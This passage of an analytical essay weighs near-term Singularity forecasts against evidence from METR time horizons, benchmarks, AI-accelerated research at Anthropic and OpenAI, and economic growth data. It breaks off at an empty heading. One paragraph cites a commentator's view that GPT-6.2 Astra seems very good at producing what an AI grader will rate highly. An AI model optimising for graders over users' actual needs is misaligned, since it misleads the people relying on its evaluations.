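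None of these groups supports 2029 for human-level AI under a demanding definition, but none makes Kurzweil's 2045 look absurd, which is a change from 2016. He and the experts disagree partly because they use different definitions. A machine that passed the bet's Turing test in 2029 would satisfy him but fall well short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Well-informed people can also agree on the definition and still disagree about the odds. In November 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives around 20%.

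Nearly all of the difference concerns what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which ten years of progress happens in perhaps six months, without extra chips and with little extra human-made data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating all AI research, that they are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate greatly. He expects current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI systems need to learn from, to disappear quickly once that happens.

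These probabilities are not very far apart, as both men acknowledged, so the outcome won't settle much about whose estimate was better. An observer might trust them equally and treat Kokotajlo's estimate as 50% and Erdil's as 20%. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, that observer should be only about 62% confident that Erdil's estimate was better. If the explosion happens before then, the observer should be about 71% confident that Kokotajlo's was.

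Erdil is a sceptic only in comparison with forecasters such as Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040, before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, though he had earlier appeared in a 2025 interview with Patel titled *AGI is still 30 years away*.

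## Measured performance of current AI systems

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on how soon AI systems can do AI research without people, and tests of today's systems provide direct evidence on that question. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years rely most on METR's test of how long a task an AI system can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project called the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

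### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a person with the right expertise takes to do it. As METR explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often fail because they cannot string many actions together, even when they have the skills for each one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

1. METR times skilled people on a collection of software and research tasks, which take from a few seconds to more than eight hours.
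2. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

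On a logistic curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by a fixed number. Suppose that number is two and a model's horizon, the task length at which its odds are even, is 16 hours. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours. If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, where the horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at the given success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours off METR's chart. An employer who can't check every result needs much better than even odds, so the 50% figure overstates how long a task they could safely hand over. However, if the 50% horizon stays four times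 as long as the 80% horizon, both double at the same pace, and a forecaster who insists on 80% has to wait only two doublings longer to reach a given task length.

### The trend and where it leads

The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the estimates METR (2026) published in January. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

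| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
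| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | – |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 2025 figures are probably a little high.

The doubling time depends on the start date of the fit and on the tasks used. METR calculated 196 days from all models since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023 and 89 days from those since 2024. The last figure is based on METR's current set of 228 tasks, and was 109 days with its earlier set of 170.

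Extending the trend at a fast and a slow rate from Opus 4.5, which stood at 5.3 hours in late November 2025, shows how much this matters.

| Horizon reached | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | February 2027 | August 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 11.9 | October 2028 | May 2032 |

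Each further doubling widens the gap by 111 days. At the fast rate, systems would be able to complete year-long tasks about when the *AI 2027* scenario requires it, and at the slow rate, more than two years later. These dates do not predict when superintelligence will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon a system needs to take over AI research, or whether any time horizon is enough.

Results since November 2025 favour the fast rate, though not decisively. For Opus 4.6, released in February, the fast rate predicts a horizon of 9 to 10 hours and the slow rate about 7. Both fall within the wide interval around the measured 12 hours. By the end of March, the fast rate predicts about 14 hours and the slow rate about 8, while Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Seven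 weeks later, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

### Why the long end is unreliable

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The main reason is that it had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, a handful of results can move its measured horizon by many hours.

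The statistical fit also has a weakness for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

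Models were passing through that easy range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth that METR measured may reflect tasks that were longer but not much harder. But the horizon still doubled faster than every 200 days after models left that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, with a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 5.3 hours, a doubling about every 113 days. That estimate is based on only two models, each with a wide uncertainty interval.

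In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) extends Walsh's quibble about scales into a more basic objection. He argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so such a measure cannot show whether ability is growing exponentially. The time horizon has a familiar unit, but moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller improvement than moving from one-month to two-month tasks. Lewis's objection holds against claims that AI is getting "exponentially better", but a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will manage month-long tasks does not need equal steps, as long as the trend continues.

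METR has since enlarged its test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

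### The Epoch index and three benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, so a shortage of long tasks affects it less. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

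Naam notes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which matches METR's figure for the period since 2023. The index is therefore evidence of rapid progress, but it gives less support to the 89-day doubling time. It also shows no obvious acceleration at the frontier since GPT-5, because the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months.

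Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day.

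The two September scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test and manage what it can remember. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the 99.9% from one that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one to compare with the scores from March and July. The higher score shows how much a model can gain from software that suits it, which helps in estimating the model's best performance.

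FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch, which runs the test, later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on it, or 42 of 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections can't explain a rise from two or three problems to nearly all of them.

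SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects, has worse problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The benchmark also passes some work that its users wouldn't accept. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

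Both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved within 14 months. Critics' claims in early 2026 that AI could not handle unfamiliar puzzles were soon out of date. But developers know what these tests measure and can train for that kind of problem. Once scores reach the top, a test also can't show whether progress continues.

### Test tasks and office tasks

METR's tasks have clear goals and most have automatic checks, but daily work often has neither. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real tasks, so critics can now compare the benchmarks with company data.

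OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that the success rate of the company's agents at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI measured the success rates itself and estimated how long people would have taken.

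Naam used these data and Google's to calculate time horizons at 80% success. He got about 9 minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after a generous adjustment for tasks that were impossible as described. Horizons that forecasters infer from capability scores and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. He puts the gap between real work and the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold.

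Part of the gap comes from different human baselines. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such experts, a 33-fold difference shrinks to about threefold. The adjustment for impossible tasks also matters, because if one task in ten fails when a researcher describes it badly or a tool breaks, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says different assumptions about such tasks would not change his conclusions much.

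A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so real-world horizons would reach today's benchmark level in about 15 months if they doubled every 89 days. Naam's more important claim is therefore that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than that. In September he interpreted OpenAI's figures for January to July as flat, and in November he argued that the 80% horizon had fallen further behind the forecasts between June and October.

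OpenAI's figures support him at 80% success but not at 50%. In October, agents did better at tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had done in March at tasks half as long (23%). The length they could handle at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Drawing a logistic curve through the two results for each month gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
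|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Two results a month are too few for precise estimates, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern suggests that agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. This progress is very useful to someone who can run ten attempts and keep the best, but of little use to someone who has to rely on a single attempt.

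According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its staff may give agents different tasks as models improve. Success rates will understate the gain in ability if staff assign harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit an agent.

The newest models show another way scores and usefulness can diverge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but an AI that has learned to please graders would do better on tests than at work.

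### How much AI research AI systems do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025. In September, it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Neither figure measures how much Claude speeds up research. A model can write most of the code while people decide what to build, and some of that code might not have been worth writing by hand.

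OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

People also still supply most of the ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports what OpenAI staff said about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in safety and in post-training (the training stages after pre-training) credited people with all the main ideas. Pre-training specialists said they had developed some ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI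 at judging which ideas deserved attention but doubted this would last.

Independent researchers have tested whether agents can do without such guidance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

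Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to please. But METR found the same weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support Cindy Wu's objection that Patel skips the hard parts of AI research, such as designing reliable tests, but the weakness may not last. Agents failed at most four-hour tasks in March 2026 and succeeded at many more of them by October.

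### Has research become faster?

The pace of improvement is better evidence than AI's share of the work, because it captures only the help that makes a difference. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

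Anthropic uses the threshold of two as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including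 every developer's models gives 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. OpenAI's data fit his view better than they fit a general doubling. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

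Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models are only part of the evidence. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 the company had published for an earlier model. Outsiders can't see those models, so they can't tell whether the latest results mark a lasting change or a few good months.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and attributes most of it to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running agents.

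Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

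By Amdahl's law, even a true twelvefold gain on half of the work would make the whole only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the gain is more modest, with each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it was better than asking for a rating because people usually think harder about a trade.

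Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the decision. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

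The report nonetheless convinced some forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that the pace keeps rising, but METR's figure of 1.9 could also come from a company that sped up once and then held a steady pace.

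## Adoption, productivity and growth data

The acceleration that METR measured took place inside one company. If AI is about to transform the economy, national statistics should eventually show faster growth in output and in productivity (output per hour worked). In a passage from *The Singularity Is Nearer* that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, even though information technology was changing business in many ways. He called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade.

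### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017; final journal version 2021) worked out how economic data would look if a singularity were approaching. By "singularity" he means a point at which economic growth takes off, with 20% a year as the threshold.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, and the capital improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards capital, whose share of income approaches 100%. Computers then earn the income that pays for more and better computers,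 and the growth rate becomes

g = h + s × c × e^(ht),

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people save, and c is a constant. The last term grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself has no upper limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%.

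Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| If a singularity were near | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital would replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would be rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income would be rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, but 80% is due around 2100 |
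| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital would make up more of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Industries that use computers would show gains that the statistics on computers had missed | No broad gain up to 2014 | Failed |

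Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His productivity result supports him best, because a singularity consists of faster productivity growth. The two dates are much less reliable, since they depend on how fast capital improves. In his model, with the elasticity at 1.25, capital's share takes about 79 years to rise from 40% to 80% if effective capital per worker grows by 12% a year, but 22 years if it grows by 50% a year. Extending the 2000–2015 trend assumes that AI will not speed up the improvement, and the forecasters dispute that assumption.

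An elasticity near 1 may not rule out runaway growth either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines learn from the data that economic activity produces. More capital yields more data, which makes capital more productive. In the model, output becomes infinite in finite time even if labour and capital are initially poor substitutes, because machines eventually become good enough to replace people within each task. The result is theoretical and does not establish when the process would start, but it weakens the first test as a warning sign.

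### The same tests on later data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests, on productivity, capital's share of income and information capital. The researchers dropped two others because they are hard to measure, and his fourth test, on the capital-output ratio, because its direction is unclear. Machines that build machines would produce more and more output per unit of capital, so the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equations also imply a falling ratio, since output ends up growing faster than the capital stock, so the test provides little evidence.

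The edition of 1 July 2026 found no decisive evidence of a transformation:

- **Strong evidence (2 indicators):** capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets.
- **Mild evidence (4):** real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of how much of the capital stock consists of computing equipment and software.
- **Neutral (6):** output growth, both measures of productivity growth, energy use, and two measures of how much of an industry's product comes from capital along its whole supply chain.

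An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of what past data predict, and as strong evidence if it is above the 95th. Six of the 12 indicators are above the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But the baseline assumes that each trend went flat in 2010. Both of the "strong" indicators have continued a rise that began long before today's AI, so they are poor evidence that AI is changing anything.

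Real interest rates are more interesting because they depend on what people expect. An earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated them neutral. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest. In the simplest textbook model, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to the real interest rate. The ten-year rate is high, but not clearly outside its historical range. Bond investors evidently don't expect growth of 20% a year within the decade, though they have no special knowledge of AI.

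*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) instead proposes testing whether AI makes a dollar's worth of capital steadily more productive. In 75 years of American data, electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper, but none had this effect. If AI did so by even 1% a year, economic growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical life of capital goods. The test is clear, but the result won't be known until well into the 2030s.

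### Gordon's slowdown and Hanson's jumps

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the fastest progress is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electric light, running water, the car and antibiotics, changed almost every part of life and could do so only once, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. He estimates that total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) rose by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 0.57% a year between 1970 and 1994. Its growth recovered to 1.03% a year between 1994 and 2004, then fell to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014. Computing power per dollar grew exponentially throughout the slowdown, so the trend on Kurzweil's chart does not automatically carry over to the economy.

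In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer makes a similar case from everyday life. He points out that most of the fall in American infant mortality came before the digital age. Of every 1,000 babies born in 1900, about 100 died before their first birthday, compared with about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. But percentages are a fairer comparison, because a death rate can't fall below zero. By deBoer's figures, infant mortality fell about 2.3% a year from 1900 to 1970 and about 2.2% a year afterwards. In the past thirty years the decline has slowed to about 1% a year, which supports his point about computers but not his choice of 1970 as the turning point.

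Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a slowdown within one era is little evidence about the next. He divides history into growth modes, in which the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Even with perfect records, an economist in 1700 would have seen centuries of slow growth and no sign of the coming acceleration.

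Econlib (2008) reproduces Hanson's estimate that a third jump of the same kind would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, with the world economy doubling every week to every month. (Those factors would actually shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months.) Hanson accepts Gordon's premise that innovators use up the easy ideas first, but adds that a larger economy can explore more ideas at once and that either effect may be stronger.

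Hanson's argument shows that Gordon can't rule out a jump, but two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern. They also don't support Kurzweil's dates. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used historical trends to estimate that a switch to much faster growth would come around 2150. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that past accelerations may have come from population growth, which is now slowing. Based on economic arguments alone, the same participant put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at somewhat below 50%. Forecasters who expect automated researchers to make up for slower population growth are relying on AI rather than on the historical pattern.

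### Quiggin's review of Kurzweil

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* when it came out. His *Singularity draft review* (2005) notes that the book took six weeks to reach him by post, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He saw computing improving at tremendous speed but progress elsewhere slowing to a crawl. For example, Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelling more slowly.

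A reader replied that the delay had nothing to do with technology, because a publishing contract could have given Quiggin a local edition or a download. This reply does little to defend Kurzweil, because Quiggin still had to wait for the post even though the technology existed.

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously, however. He wrote that if computing becomes a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, people may go on using computers for much the same purposes, in which case computing becomes almost free and stops adding to growth. Alternatively, digital methods may take over one sector after another, and each new sector then improves as fast as computing does. This happened in communications around 1990, when the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%.

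When computing gets cheaper, whether people spend more or less on it in total depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount they buy responds to price. They spend more if it is above 1 and less if it is below 1, though they buy more computing in both cases.

Suppose households spend 10% of their budget on computing and 90% on everything else. Computing gets a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and does so again over the next twenty, while the rest of the economy does not improve. The results below use a standard demand formula.

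| Elasticity | Computing's share of spending after 20 years | Yearly growth in living standards, years 1–20 | Yearly growth, years 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 15% | 38% |

In the first row, households use about 35 times as much computing after twenty years but are only 23% better off. The second thousandfold improvement makes them less than 1% better off, because by then they were spending almost nothing on computing. In the last row, the same twenty years of improvement makes them more than 16 times better off. Steady growth requires an elasticity very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge.

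Nordhaus also tested the demand side, using 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology gained share, but demand for it was not consistently elastic. In the Stanford data, computing equipment's share of business equipment has only now returned to its level of the early 2000s. These findings suggest an elasticity near 1, at least for the uses computers have had so far.

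Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* and applied the argument to AI. He wrote that if superintelligent agents become real, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He found the second outcome a little more plausible but said no one can be sure.

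His uncertainty is justified, because past demand for computing is a poor guide to demand for a machine that can do any job. The table treats computing and "everything else" as separate products, but an AI system that could teach, build and nurse would make everything else cheaper too. The 90% of spending that did not change in the example would then start to change. Quiggin's argument therefore works well against anyone who, like Kurzweil, predicts a transformed economy from the price of chips, but less well against a forecaster who gives separate reasons for expecting AI to do nearly all work.

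### Why useful inventions spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that employers would take time to adopt even a machine that could do most jobs. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building applications that use them, and getting people to adopt those applications. Methods can improve within months, but a useful application needs reliability that the underlying model often lacks, and organisations then have to change how they work.

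One of their examples is a program that a large American hospital software company sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct predictions came too late to help. The developers could have learned this only by watching doctors use the program, and the pace of hospital work limits how quickly anyone can learn that way.

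Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. AI should spread faster, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. But the comparison is about reorganising firms around a new technology, which takes longer than installing a program.

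In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas show that someone can accept most of the technologists' claims about AI and still expect modest economic growth. They believe AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said the coming decade could see 30% or more.

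One good reply from forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion is that AI research itself needs very little diffusion. In *AI 2027*, the first important users of the new AI agents are the few thousand people who build them. They understand the tools, control their own working methods, and don't have to persuade hospitals or factories to change. Anthropic's rapid switch to code written mostly by Claude is consistent with this.

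The reply only partly protects a forecast of when a laboratory will build superintelligence. The laboratory needs chips and power stations, which the ordinary economy supplies at its own pace, and enough revenue from customers to justify the expense. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about applications, it also needs experience from real workplaces before its systems can do real jobs. The reply does not defend Kurzweil's forecast at all, because his Singularity depends on diffusion.

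### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Adoption outside the laboratories has been much slower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms saying yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the wording of the question unchanged. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would pass 50% in 2031. The survey counts any use, so a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

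Time spent using AI is a better measure of adoption. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day, and that the share of all work hours involving it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. If AI made people a third more productive during those hours, it would raise output per hour across the economy by about 1.9%. About half a percentage point of that would come from the increase between late 2024 and mid-2025. This is a noticeable gain for such a new technology, but nowhere near an economic singularity.

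Large firms have moved faster, but with little visible effect on their earnings. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. One would expect this from Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but also if the agents weren't very useful. A survey of managers can't distinguish between these explanations, and a company may also use AI to cut prices or improve its service without earning more.

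Programming is the best place to look for a large effect, because AI is better at it than at most work and programmers adopted it early. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared what programmers produce with what reaches users. MIT Sloan summarised their findings in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

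By Amdahl's law, those first two figures would result if writing code made up a little over a third of the work of releasing software. If that part goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest does not speed up, the whole goes about 1.3 times as fast. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it, and reviewing other people's changes. Downloads also depend on demand, the subject of Quiggin's question, and people have only so much use for another app. The study measures finished software in an open market, where new products compete for users. An AI laboratory is the only user of the software it writes for its own research, so a lack of demand would not slow that research, though slow reviewing and testing might.

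### Has productivity risen?

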